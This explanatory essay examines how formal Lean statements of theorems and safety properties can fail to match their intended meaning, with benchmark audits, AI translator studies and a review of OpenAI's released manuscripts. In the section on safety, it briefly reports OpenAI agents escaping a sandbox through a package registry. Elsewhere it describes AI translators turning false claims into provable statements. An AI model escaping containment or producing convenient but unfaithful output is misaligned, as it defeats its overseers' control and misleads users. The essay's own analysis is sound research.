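# Mathematics as a best case for faithful formal specification

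## The argument from mathematical errors to safety specifications

Formal verification means proving, with a computer checking every step, that something such as a theorem, a program or the control logic of an aircraft meets its formal specification. A formal specification states the requirements it must meet in a logical language, where each sentence has one fixed meaning. A specification meant to rule out a bad outcome, such as two trains on the same stretch of track, is a safety property in the broad sense of the term.

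A proof of this kind is about as strong a guarantee as people know how to give, but it covers exactly what the specification covers. If people leave something they care about out of the specification, the proof is still valid. The specification gap is the difference between what a formal specification means and what people wanted it to mean.

This gap seems like it should be smallest in mathematics, where concepts have exact definitions and experts mostly agree on what a theorem means. Yet mathematicians and AI systems sometimes translate theorems wrongly into formal language. Some people conclude that specifications of safety, which rest on much vaguer notions such as harm, must go wrong at least as often.

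### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is software in which people and, increasingly, AI systems write definitions, statements and proofs in a language strict enough for a machine to check. The main one for this subject is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013, according to Lean's reference manual. Its users usually build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that human experts have reviewed.

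Much of Lean exists for convenience, including editor support, automation, and ways for users to write their own automation. However a proof was produced, Lean turns it into an expression in a minimal language and passes it to the kernel, a small program that only checks such expressions. *What is the kernel?*, an explanatory page on Lean's design, says that a small kernel lets people verify a proof without relying on the code behind the convenient features. Others can also write their own kernel and check the proof again. Kernels do have bugs, and Lean (2026) fixed one on 28 July that let a malicious program "prove" any theorem, but that risk is separate from the risk of a wrong statement.

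Lean can determine whether a theorem follows from the definitions and axioms, but according to its manual, it cannot determine whether the theorem's statement is the one its author intended.

The kernel cannot check whether a formal expression matches what someone meant by an English sentence or had in mind, because it only relates formal expressions to one another. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2025) reviews 81 papers on the automatic translation of ordinary language into formal language. It defines a correct translation relative to a "semantic equivalence criterion", an account of what it takes for the two versions to mean the same thing for the task at hand. In practice, people use a stand-in for this criterion. They compare the translation with an expert's, test whether the translated problem yields the known answer, or have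 somebody read it. Each of these can miss a mistake. For example, a translated problem can give the right answer for the wrong reason. Mensfelt and colleagues write that a fully formal and automated check of equivalence "appears impossible even in principle", because the meaning of natural language is itself informal. They leave open whether an AI system could learn to judge the match as people do. Such a system could still make mistakes, as human readers do, and the kernel could not certify its judgement.

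### Fermat's Last Theorem with zeros

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a project to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, gives a very small example of a wrong statement in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret claims of computer-checked proof. The theorem, which Fermat wrote down around 1637 and Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s, is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard's version takes two lines of Lean. One line announces a mathematical statement and gives it the theorem's name. The other is the statement:

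`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n+b^n ≠ c^n`

In words, the statement is that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is different from cⁿ. It looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, and it compiles, which means that every symbol is defined in Lean and the sentence is well formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers, ℕ, include 0. If a = b = c = 0 and n = 3, both sides equal 0. There are infinitely many counterexamples even with only one variable set to 0, such as 0³ + 5³ = 5³.

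Lean's ℕ includes zero, but the "natural numbers" in the informal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem do not. Lean's convention is not wrong, but it has to be accounted for when the theorem is formalized. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) describes how an AI system working on the theorem might assume that zeros are allowed and return a formally certified proof that the theorem is false. Lean would be correct to accept every step of that proof.

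The repair is to add three conditions:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a ≠ 0 → b ≠ 0 → c ≠ 0 → a^n+b^n ≠ c^n`

This is essentially the version in Mathlib, which excludes only nontrivial solutions. It is faithful, meaning that it has the same meaning as its source. Buzzard's two lines are a misformalization, an unfaithful formal statement that the software accepts.

A misformalized specification can be too strong or too weak. It is too strong if it excludes cases it should admit, as Buzzard's does by ruling out solutions with zeros, which Fermat never denied. It is too weak if it admits cases it should exclude. If somebody had written n = 3 in place of n ≥ 3, the statement would be compatible with a solution in fifth powers, and it would be far easier to prove. A team at a conference in Luminy formalized the n = 3 case for Mathlib in March 2024, as *First Reductions Of The Problem* records. There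 was no Lean proof of the whole theorem until more than two years later.

In the extreme case, a statement that is too weak is vacuous, meaning that nothing can meet its conditions. Adding the condition n < 3 to the repaired version makes it true, because no number is both at least 3 and less than 3. Real cases are harder to spot. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, Anthropic's timeline of the work, gives an example from August 2026, when its AI model Claude was writing a Lean proof of the theorem. Claude examined an intermediate statement about any whole number i and noticed that the objects in question could match only when p − 1 divides 2i, for a certain prime p. For other values of i, the statement was true but applied to nothing. This did no harm, since the statement still had content for the remaining values.

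Whether a wording is too weak can also depend on the number system it is applied to. Mathlib has a relaxed variant of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows certain solutions built from units, which are elements with a multiplicative inverse. For the natural numbers, the two versions are equivalent. In a field, such as the rational numbers, every nonzero element is a unit, so the variant allows every solution and is trivially true.

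The direction of a mistake affects whether anyone notices it. Buzzard's false statement compiles, but no proof of it will, so somebody who tries to prove it gets stuck and eventually rechecks the statement. If a statement is too weak, the proof goes through, perhaps sooner than expected, and the software accepts it. (A statement that is too strong but true does no damage in mathematics, since it implies the intended one.) This is a problem for safety properties, because the mistakes that let bad outcomes through are the ones that make the proof easier.

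Claude's finished proof shows how much can depend on a short statement. It ran to 13 million lines, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that it used only Lean's three standard axioms. Humans wrote one line of Lean for the project, the statement of the goal. A program confirmed that this goal matched Mathlib's statement of the theorem, which a computer can do because both statements are formal. People know that Mathlib's statement expresses Fermat's theorem from reading it. Claude's agents also checked one another's intermediate statements and caught several false ones early, but a bad intermediate statement could only have wasted their time. Readers need to understand only the goal and the definitions it uses, because the kernel checks the rest.

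### From theorems to safety

A program's specification can differ from what people intended, just as a theorem's formal statement can. In *Math for AI safety*, which invites mathematicians to work in the field, Levine (2026) imagines an AI tool that proves inequalities. One of the tool's failures is to give a correct formal proof of something weaker than the mathematician intended, which Levine classes as a gap in the definition of the desired behavior. He then considers a content recommender that is supposed to benefit its users. Nobody has defined "benefit", and the company measures time spent on the platform, so content that leaves people angry or addicted can score well.

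The step from the inequality tool to the recommender is, roughly, the a fortiori argument: what goes wrong in the easy case should go wrong in the hard one too. An older argument has the same shape. The essay *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* starts from the observation that published proofs, supposedly the most reliable knowledge humans have, turn out to contain errors, and infers a limit on how confident anyone should be in any belief. Proof assistants have since removed most of the worry about the proofs themselves. The newer argument is about the statements:

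1. Mathematical concepts are precise, so whoever formalizes a theorem is aiming at a meaning that specialists agree on.
2. People and AI systems nevertheless sometimes write unfaithful formal statements of theorems.
3. The concepts in safety specifications, such as harm, are less precise.
4. The less precise a concept is, the more often formal statements of it will be unfaithful.
5. Therefore safety specifications will be unfaithful at least as often as formal statements of theorems.

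The least controversial part of the argument is that mathematics is precise. Klowden and Tao recall that in 2011 Edward Nelson claimed that the standard axioms of arithmetic were inconsistent, which was very far from the mainstream view. Others pointed out a subtle flaw in his argument, Nelson accepted it, and the matter was closed. Disputes about what counts as harm do not usually end that way. Researchers have also found unfaithful statements of theorems in the collections of problems they use to test AI systems, and have measured how often they occur.

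*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives a reason to think safety concepts are less precise than mathematical ones, which is that a foolproof specification of unacceptable behavior could require spelling out an exponentially large number of behaviors. A commenter on the post *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives an example. We can specify that a program never affects anything outside itself, but that is too strong for a useful program. Once the program may act on the world, somebody has to specify that no sequence of innocent-looking requests ever triggers an unknown bug in some database server elsewhere on the internet, and the commenter sees no way to write that down. Steve Omohundro, who advocates provably safe systems, replies in the same discussion that he wants proofs of narrower properties, such as that adversaries of a specified class cannot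 extract cryptographic keys. That notion is fairly precise, perhaps nearly as precise as many in mathematics. The strength of the argument therefore depends largely on which safety specifications it is about, and these differ among proposals for provably safe AI.

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, give a reason besides vagueness to expect more errors in safety specifications than in mathematical ones. A proof of safety applies to a deployed system only if the proof checker is sound, the underlying theory is consistent, the definitions are adequate, and the mathematical model matches the system that people actually run. A proof in mathematics needs only the first three conditions. Kang and Kim's example is the sandbox, an isolated test environment, from which OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026. The tests had treated one component, a package registry,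 as a channel for downloading software, but the real registry could also be made to send requests of its own. They note that a safety proof about the modelled sandbox would have been valid, and the agents would have escaped anyway.

The argument also assumes, usually without stating it, that less precise concepts are more likely to be formalized incorrectly. Counts of mistaken theorem statements don't test this assumption directly, because they include only precise concepts, but it seems plausible, since a vaguer idea gives a translator more ways to get it wrong.

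The strength of this argument depends on how people interpret its conclusion, and they seem to interpret it in at least three ways. Some take it as a qualitative warning that a verified system may still have the wrong specification, so nobody should treat the word "proved" as settling the matter. The Fermat example is nearly enough to support that warning by itself.

Others claim that an unreviewed first draft of a safety specification, whether by a person or an AI system, is at least as likely to be unfaithful as a first attempt at a theorem statement. Testing this would take drafts of comparable length by comparably skilled authors in both fields.

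The most ambitious version is numerical, and concerns what survives review. If some percentage of reviewed theorem statements are still unfaithful, then at least that percentage of reviewed safety specifications are too. This does not follow from the claim about drafts. Let d be the share of drafts that are unfaithful, and c the catch rate, the share of those that review finds before anyone relies on them. If reviewers correct whatever they find, the residual error rate, the share still unfaithful after review, is

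r = d × (1 − c).

In a hypothetical example, 10% of theorem drafts are unfaithful and review catches half of those, leaving 5%. Among safety drafts, 30% are unfaithful and review catches 90% of those, leaving 3%. The finished safety specifications are then more faithful than the finished theorem statements, even though their drafts were unfaithful three times as often. If review caught only half of the unfaithful safety drafts, 15% would remain, and the mathematical error rate would be a lower bound on the safety rate. The numerical claim therefore needs a premise about review that the numbered argument does not contain.

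Three differences between the fields affect that premise and may undermine the argument. Mathematics has a ground truth, so a reader who objects to the zeros in Buzzard's statement is correct, but two careful readers of a definition of harm may disagree with no fact to settle it. Mathematics also has expert reviewers who know both the subject and the formal language, while a safety specification may need someone who understands logic, software and, say, toxicology. However, the stakes in mathematics are low, so a mistaken theorem statement can remain in a collection of test problems for years with little incentive for anyone to check it. People whose lives depend on a specification have reason to pay for much more checking.

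## Errors in benchmark theorem statements written by people and by AI

Researchers have counted unfaithful statements most carefully in benchmarks, the collections of problems used to test AI systems that prove theorems. These benchmarks pair each English problem with a Lean statement for the system to prove. The kernel checks the proofs, and the system's score is the share of problems it solves. Anyone who relies on that score assumes the Lean statements are faithful.

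miniF2F and ProofNet are the most scrutinized benchmarks. miniF2F, released in 2021, contains 488 problems from textbooks and competitions, up to the International Mathematical Olympiad. ProofNet, released in 2023, contains 371 statements from undergraduate mathematics.

### Contest problems

For years, people found errors in miniF2F a few at a time. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) mentions five found as late as April 2025. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) treated the benchmark as a contest in which a machine has to read each problem in English, translate it into Lean and prove the translation. The machine gets credit only if the theorem it proved is the one the contest asked for. They compared the English and Lean versions of all 488 problems by hand, went back to the official contest wording, and rewrote whatever did not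 match. They also proved every corrected statement in Lean, so no statement in the new version is false, though some could still be unfaithful.

They found discrepancies between the English and the Lean in more than half of the problems, and errors in about 40% of the Lean statements. The larger figure presumably includes problems where the fault was in the English, such as a missing condition or a wrong answer. Of the 488 problems, 185 (38%) had one of three kinds of fault in the Lean. The table shows how many of these the AI prover Goedel-V2 solved before and after the correction.

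| Fault in the Lean statement | Problems | Solved before correction | Solved after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified | 88 | 75 | 68 |
| Excessively simplified | 81 | 73 | 55 |
| Unprovable | 16 | 0 | 9 |

Some of the simplifications are mistakes. One problem is to find the x that makes the infinitely nested square root √(x + √(x + …)) equal to 9. The answer is 72, but the Lean version only required a proof that 9 = √(x + 9), without solving for x. A 1983 IMO problem is to prove an inequality about the side lengths of a triangle and determine when equality holds. The Lean version left out the second part. When Ospanov and colleagues restored it, a prover that had proved the inequality failed on the full problem.

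Others are debatable. In a problem from a 1990 contest, the Lean version adds three conditions saying that the denominators in an equation are not zero, which most readers would take for granted. Another problem asks for the distance between the two points where y = x² meets x + y = 1. The Lean version leaves out the curves and asks for the distance between two different pairs of numbers that satisfy both equations. Ospanov and colleagues class this as excessively simplified because it gives the prover the coordinates, but many mathematicians would accept it as a fair statement of the problem. The 40% is therefore the error rate by the standard of a strict contest judge. Counting only the excessive simplifications and the unprovable statements gives 97 problems, or 20%, and the unprovable ones alone are 3%.

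The unprovable statements came from slips such as a missing pair of brackets or the wrong function from Mathlib. One problem is to prove that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778, given that the cube root of r plus its reciprocal is 3. To suit its more general theory, Mathlib defines fractional powers of negative numbers so that (−8) to the power 1/3 is 1, not −2 as in school textbooks. Ospanov and colleagues proved in Lean that, under this definition, some negative r meets the condition but makes the conclusion false.

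Of the 185 faults, 169 made the problem easier and 16 made it impossible. This imbalance would make sense if people mostly notice the mistakes that block a proof. Goedel-V2 solved 73 of the 81 oversimplified problems.

The faults also distorted the scores. On the 244 problems of the test half, with a translator called Kimina and Goedel-V2 as the prover, the pipeline scored 77.5% when proofs of excessively simplified versions counted as solutions. It scored 49.2% when they did not. On the corrected benchmark the strict score rose to 69.7%, or 61.5% on a harder variant that restores the original competition format, where the system often has to find the answer as well. (The paper's abstract gives the improvement as 40% to 70%, which seems to combine one prover's starting score with another's final score.)

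### Textbook exercises

*Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) found mistakes in 118 of the 371 ProofNet statements then available in Lean (31.8%) and led to a corrected set. In *Ground False*, An, Min and colleagues (2026) audited 367 ProofNet statements using attempts to prove or refute each one in Lean, an AI judge and human reviewers. They found that 204 (56%) were unfaithful: 104 were false as written, and the other 100 were not false but did not match the exercise. They released corrected versions as ProofNet-Verified.

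One of those corrections shows how small the difference can be. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) traces the error to a convention in Sheldon Axler's linear algebra textbook, which says early on that F stands for either the real or the complex numbers. A much later exercise depends on that convention without repeating it. The ProofNet statement of the exercise covered only the complex numbers, so it was too weak, and the experts who wrote it missed the error. The corrected statement covers both.

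False statements are a much larger share of the faults in ProofNet (104 of 204) than in miniF2F (16 of 185). This may be because researchers have run provers on miniF2F for years, and failed proofs exposed some of its false statements, while many have used ProofNet mainly to test translation, which requires no proofs.

The two ProofNet counts may cover slightly different versions of the files, and the later reviewers may have been stricter, so the rise from 118 to 204 does not measure how many errors the first audit missed. But an audit can miss errors, and its corrections can contain new ones. The appendix of the miniF2F re-examination includes a corrected multiple-choice problem whose Lean version offers the answers 2, 4, 6, 30 and 32, while the contest's options include 0, 1 and log₂ 5. The right answer, 2, is on both lists, so the statement is provable, and a proof would not have revealed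 the mismatch.

Auditors also raise false alarms. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, use another of Axler's exercises as their example of a missing condition. Given a linear map T on a finite-dimensional space V, the exercise asks for a subspace U that shares only the zero vector with the null space of T and that T maps onto its whole range. The Lean version does not say that V is finite-dimensional, and they write that the theorem needs this condition, but it is true without it. Every subspace of any vector space has a complement, by the axiom of choice, which is one of Lean's standard axioms, and a complement of the null space works as U. The Lean statement therefore generalizes the exercise, and a proof of it also proves the exercise. Error counts are probably still too low overall, because it is easier to miss a subtle mistake than to report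 one that isn't there, but they are not strict minimums.

A machine can certify some faults without human judgment. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that search Lean statements for known pitfalls, many of which arise because Lean gives every calculation an answer. In Lean, 2/0 is 0, the square root of −1 is 0, and 2 − 3 is 0 in the natural numbers. These values can change the meaning of a condition that looks harmless on paper. The programs gave 4,833 warnings on about 10,000 problems in 13 versions of five benchmarks. Of these warnings, 398 came with a machine-checked certificate, for example that the statement is false or that its conditions are impossible to meet. The researchers caution that these numbers are not error rates, because several of the 13 versions are copies of one another. The programs also cannot check whether a statement matches the meaning of its source.

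Sometimes the error is already in the original problem. One problem in ProverBench, another benchmark, gives the formula x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ for the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy, where u = y − 2x. This swaps x and u. The correct formula is u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, so a faithful translation of the problem would be a false theorem.

### Who checked the statements

Kunhao Zheng, Jesse Michael Han and Stanislas Polu wrote the miniF2F paper, and Zhangir Azerbayev and five colleagues wrote the ProofNet paper. They were capable, but as An and colleagues point out, only a benchmark's own authors judged whether its statements were faithful, and the statements came without proofs, which would at least have exposed the false ones. By contrast, Mathlib's contributors must have their definitions approved by other experts, who then build on them.

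After a benchmark comes out, machines attempt thousands of its problems, but people read few of them. Corrections also spread poorly. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list five widely used versions of miniF2F, some with undocumented fixes, and note that researchers often do not report which version they used.

The error rates of these benchmarks are residual rates (r in the formula r = d × (1 − c)) after very little review, so they are probably close to the draft rate d. An and colleagues audited six other benchmarks with the same procedure and found that the share of unfaithful statements ranged from 4.8% to 60.0%. They attribute the overall differences mainly to how the curators worked, so no single percentage describes how often mathematicians misstate theorems in Lean.

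### Three versions of the extreme value theorem

The extreme value theorem shows how a translator, human or machine, can go wrong in either direction on a theorem that every first-year student learns. It says that a continuous real-valued function on a nonempty compact set reaches a maximum somewhere in the set. For sets of real numbers, compact means closed and bounded. A faithful Lean version is:

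`∀ (K : Set ℝ) (f : ℝ → ℝ), IsCompact K → K.Nonempty → ContinuousOn f K → ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x`

In words, for every set K of real numbers and every function f, if K is compact and nonempty and f is continuous on K, then there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K.

If the translator leaves out `K.Nonempty`, the statement is false, because the empty set is compact and every function is continuous on it, but it contains no x. The condition is easy to forget. Many textbooks state the theorem for a closed interval from a to b without saying that a is at most b, because no reader would think otherwise. In Lean, that interval is empty when b is less than a, so a word-for-word translation of the textbook is also false.

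Now suppose that the translator keeps every condition but swaps the two quantifiers at the end:

`∀ (K : Set ℝ) (f : ℝ → ℝ), IsCompact K → K.Nonempty → ContinuousOn f K → ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x`

This statement means that for every y in K there is some x in K with f(x) ≥ f(y), which is trivially true because x can be y itself. It holds even for f(x) = x on the open interval from 0 to 1, which has no maximum. The proof takes one line and never uses the compactness or continuity conditions, so this is probably not the intended theorem.

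All three versions compile. The version without "nonempty" has no proof, like Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem, while the swapped version can be proved immediately. A version with both mistakes is still true, because an empty set has no y to check, so the swap hides the missing "nonempty".

### Statements that AI systems write

Translation systems can be biased towards the provable version of a statement. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this without paying people to read the output. They took 12,784 correct reasoning steps from solutions to mathematical problems, ranging from simple word problems to Olympiad questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then altered each step to make it false, for example by changing a length of 13 units to 12. An AI system translated both versions into Lean, and a separate prover tried to prove and to refute each translation.

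If the prover refutes the translation of a correct step, the translator has introduced an error. If it proves the translation of a false step, the translator has turned a false claim into a true one, which Cornish and colleagues call silent correction. Their summary measure is

½ × FNR + ½ × FPR + AFFR.

FNR is the share of correct steps whose translation the prover refuted, FPR is the share of false steps whose translation it proved, and AFFR is the share of all inputs for which the translator produced nothing that Lean accepted. The result is roughly a lower bound on how often the translator is unfaithful, because a translation can be wrong in ways that leave its truth unchanged, and a weak prover can only miss faults. This bound depends on the altered steps being false. Three AI judges rated 97.8% of them as properly false, and in a sample of 219, human annotators agreed with one of those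 judges 95.9% of the time.

Cornish and colleagues tested four small models trained for translation into Lean (Goedel, Herald, Kimina and StepFun) and four general-purpose models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen Plus). All four specialized models silently corrected many false steps. Goedel was the least unfaithful of the four overall and had the fewest refuted translations of correct steps, but it silently corrected false steps most often on the three harder sets of problems. Cornish and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of training systems to produce Lean statements that can be proved. The general-purpose models silently corrected false steps much less often, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were less unfaithful overall than every specialized model on every set. Some of that advantage may come from the prompt, which told the general-purpose models not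 to correct mathematical errors.

In these examples, AI models translated false claims into true formal statements. One false step was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (it should be 45). Kimina translated this with x as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the statement is vacuous and Lean accepts a proof of it. Given the false claim that a line segment is 12 units long, GPT-5.2 dropped the segment and wrote 12 = 12. Qwen Plus turned a false identity between two fractions into one about natural numbers, where Lean rounds both fractions down to 0. These statements are all too weak, but a person who checked only whether the proofs went through would approve them.

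The material in FaithformBench goes only up to Olympiad level. For *MathAtlas*, Patel, Arias and colleagues (2026) extracted about 52,000 definitions, theorems, exercises, examples and proofs from 103 graduate textbooks and had AI systems translate the statements and definitions into Lean. The best system got 9.8% of the statements and 16.7% of the definitions right, meaning Lean accepted the translation and an AI judge called it faithful. On about 700 items that depend on the longest chains of earlier definitions, the best result was 2.6%.

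Ospanov and colleagues tested two translators, Kimina and Herald, on contest problems from the test half of the original miniF2F. With one attempt per problem, human experts accepted 88.1% of Kimina's translations and 55.3% of Herald's. On harder, graduate-level statements, Kimina got 2.3% right and Herald 1.5%. The comparison is rough because the judges and the Lean versions differed, but the drop is far too large for those differences to explain.

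Most of the failed statements at graduate level did not compile. Lean accepted only 27.3% of Kimina's statements and 19.0% of those by ReForm, the best of the statement translators. Mathlib lacks some concepts in graduate textbooks, so a translator that needs one has to define it first. These failures are not misformalizations, since nobody could rely on a statement that Lean rejects. Unfaithful statements that Lean accepts are more worrying. The AI judge found 52% of ReForm's accepted statements unfaithful, and 92% of Kimina's. For definitions, it found 41% of the accepted output unfaithful from the best system, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. A wrong definition can do more damage than a wrong theorem, because it carries the mistake into every later statement that uses it.

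Every translator in MathAtlas is an open-weight model, and most are small. The general-purpose models in FaithformBench are stronger but no longer the strongest available, so neither set of rates shows how the best systems of late 2026 would perform. The pattern of difficulty will probably change less than the rates as models improve.

### How reliable the judges are

All of these figures depend on a person or a program judging whether a statement is faithful. Human experts are the usual standard, but they are slow. Feng and colleagues had four graduate-level experts spend about eight person-months marking up 460 pairs of informal and formal statements phrase by phrase. After a second expert reviewed each pair, the final version kept 81.9% of the original marks. Experts would presumably agree more often on whether a whole statement is faithful, but the figure suggests that even specialists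 with the textbook in front of them do not always find the same correspondences.

Developers of translation systems have often relied on AI judges because they are cheap. When Ospanov and colleagues gave Herald 128 attempts per problem, an AI judge rated 97.5% of its miniF2F test translations correct, while human experts rated 62.7% correct. Part of the gap may exist because the humans read only the first translation that compiled. With a single attempt per problem, the judge was too harsh, accepting 58.6% of Kimina's translations while the humans accepted 88.1%.

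The MathAtlas figures rely on the judgments of a model called CriticLean. When Patel and colleagues tested it on 200 items from their own collection, it matched the human labels on 75% of statements and 80% of definitions, compared with 83% and 86% on two sets of easier material. Its errors must lean towards rejection for some translators. If it wrongly accepted a quarter of all unfaithful statements, at least 25% of Kimina's accepted output would have passed, but only 8.4% did. The true rates at graduate level may therefore be somewhat better than reported.

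Proof offers another way to compare a statement with its source. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, start from the set of Lean statements that competent mathematicians would accept as translations of an English statement. A candidate F is ε-faithful if

Pr[F ↔ I is provable] ≥ 1 − ε,

where I is drawn at random from that set. In other words, F has to be provably equivalent to nearly every acceptable translation.

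Taken literally, this definition treats any two theorems as the same statement, because once both are proved, each trivially implies the other. For example, it would not distinguish the faithful version of the extreme value theorem from the version with swapped quantifiers, since both are theorems. Mohammad and Sheikh's method mostly avoids this problem in practice because it gives Lean only 30 seconds and a small set of proof-search commands for each question. Lean will usually fail to prove a substantial theorem from scratch in that time, so a success suggests a real connection between the two statements. This becomes less true as automatic provers improve.

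One method uses an AI system to list consequences that the English statement should and should not have, translates those into Lean, and tests whether the candidate Lean statement has the same ones. It was tested on 2,183 pairs of English and Lean statements, some with the Lean deliberately altered by dropping conditions, swapping quantifiers and so on. It caught 89.6% of the altered statements and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the faithful ones. An AI judge caught 63.3%, and checking whether the statement compiles caught 41.2%. Real mistakes may be harder to catch than these deliberate ones, and an AI also translates the consequences from English, which can introduce the same kind of error the method is meant to detect.

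Feng and colleagues gave eight models a more demanding task. Each model saw an informal statement, its Lean version and the relevant context, and had to link each phrase to the matching piece of Lean and mark the link as faithful or not. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, reached 93.1% accuracy on the overall verdict, averaged over faithful and unfaithful items. But it found every defect in only 34.3% of the unfaithful items, and in 4.5% of those with two or more.

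The formula r = d × (1 − c), where c is the catch rate, assumes that reviewers fully correct each bad statement they catch, but a reviewer who finds and fixes only one of two defects leaves the statement unfaithful. With a judge like Astra, a review process could flag nearly all of the bad statements and still leave many of them wrong, unless someone rechecks each repaired statement.

Feng and colleagues also tested Astra without the context. For 85 items, the informal statement alone had two reasonable readings, so it did not settle whether the Lean version was faithful. An exercise of Axler's, for example, has two readings for someone who has not seen what F stands for. With the context, Astra judged both readings correctly 96.9% of the time. Without it, Astra recognized that the question was open in only 28.2% of cases, and otherwise picked a reading and gave a definite verdict.

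## Research theorems released with Lean code

Contest problems and textbook exercises have settled wording that many people have read, but a new research theorem is often stated only in the manuscript that proves it, and its statement may need concepts that Mathlib does not define. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released several hundred such theorems at once, many with Lean code.

### OpenAI's release

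An internal AI model produced the 722 manuscripts, which deal with 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of them a day after their release, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two.

None of those three had Lean code. About 45% of the manuscripts did, and according to Buzzard's post on Xena, 290 theorems had code. The post lists four questions to ask about any such code, starting with whether the Lean statement matches the informal one. For around 38 of the 290 theorems (13%), the code contains no statement of the paper's main result.

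Buzzard's example is manuscript 194, on a conjecture in commutative algebra that Christer Lech made in 1960. The conjecture concerns local rings, which describe a geometric shape near a single point. Each has a multiplicity e, a positive whole number that is 1 at a smooth point of a curve and 2 where the curve crosses itself once. Lech conjectured that if a local ring R maps to a local ring S in a well-behaved way (the technical term is "flat"), the multiplicity cannot go down:

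e(R) ≤ e(S).

The manuscript offers a proof of the full conjecture, with no restriction on the dimension, residue field or characteristic of the rings. But the Lean theorem that is supposed to express the main result is Corollary 5.4 of the manuscript. Lean has checked this corollary, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement in itself, but the full conjecture still depends on the written proof.

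In its release announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI wrote that it was sharing formalizations of "many of the proofs" and would add more as it obtained them. Buzzard's impression is that some formalizations were unfinished at the time of release, so OpenAI published what it had. The 38 are therefore a gap in coverage and shouldn't count as misformalizations. The Lean version of Corollary 5.4 may be perfectly faithful to the corollary itself. A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) believes that the code for OpenAI's manuscript on the homotopy hypothesis, a principle relating spaces to higher categories, has the same gap.

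### Real mismatches

The release contains at least one real mismatch, which Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *LeanReviewBench*. The theorem in the manuscript HyperbolicObstruction requires a two-dimensional simplicial complex, a shape glued together from points, edges and triangles. The Lean version leaves out "two-dimensional", as OpenAI's documentation acknowledges. If the theorem is about every complex of some kind, the Lean version is more general and still implies the original. If it asserts that a complex with certain properties exists, a three-dimensional example would be enough to prove the Lean version but not the manuscript's.

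Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that many of the release's informal and formal versions "diverge in subtle or significant ways". They give no count, and it is unclear how many of these divergences are coverage gaps like the one in manuscript 194. In November, Buzzard said that nobody had yet run his tests systematically on many of the papers, though he had no reason to expect failures. So the error rate for the release is unknown.

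One reason may be that such checks are hard. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025), a discussion on the Lean community's forum, the mathematician Timothy Chow says he thinks a Lean proof of some lemma or theorem in a preprint is considerably harder to deal with than a Lean proof of a famous conjecture. An average referee, he says, will struggle to tell whether the Lean theorem is the same as the one in the preprint, even with a cooperative author. Most of what OpenAI released is closer to the preprint case.

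Qiu and colleagues searched the development histories of Lean projects for places where someone seemed to have repaired a statement. They collected 197 versions of statements from 18 projects and judged 110 of them to be misaligned with their sources. That proportion is not an error rate, because they went looking for repairs. GPT-6 Astra did most of the judging, and a human decided the cases where its judgment was uncertain.

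One of the repairs, in a project on statistical learning, is titled "Fix vacuity in empirical-Bernstein CS". The theorem concerns a sequence of random gains, as in a fair game, where the expected gain in each round is zero given everything the player knows before that round. The player should learn each gain only when the round is over, but because of an off-by-one index, the old Lean code required the player to know it beforehand. The expected value of a known gain is the gain itself, so fairness forced every gain to be zero, and the theorem covered only that case.

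Venturim, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *What Has Actually Been Proved?*, compared 98 definitions, lemmas and theorems from three papers with the Lean projects based on them. For 12 items they found an equivalent Lean statement, and 23 matched only partly. The other 63 had no matching Lean statement yet, since the projects were unfinished. One partial match is a bound on how large a set of whole numbers up to N can be if no three of its members are evenly spaced. The bound has the form

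|A| ≤ N · exp(−c · (log N)^k),

where |A| is the size of the set A and k is a fixed exponent. In the paper, c is a single constant that works for every A and N. The Lean version introduces c after A and N, so c can be different for each set. That makes the bound nearly trivial: once N is at least 3, the set has to leave out at least one number, and a small enough c will always do. It is the same kind of slip as swapping the quantifiers in the extreme value theorem.

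The best count of mistakes in formalized research-level statements comes from *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026). Over ten months, the team, which includes Buzzard, wrote Lean statements by hand for the main theorems of 50 papers from the Annals, a top mathematics journal, and reviewed each one in depth. They then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look for mistakes. The models found errors in the formalizations of 11 papers (22%), all of which the human reviewers had missed.

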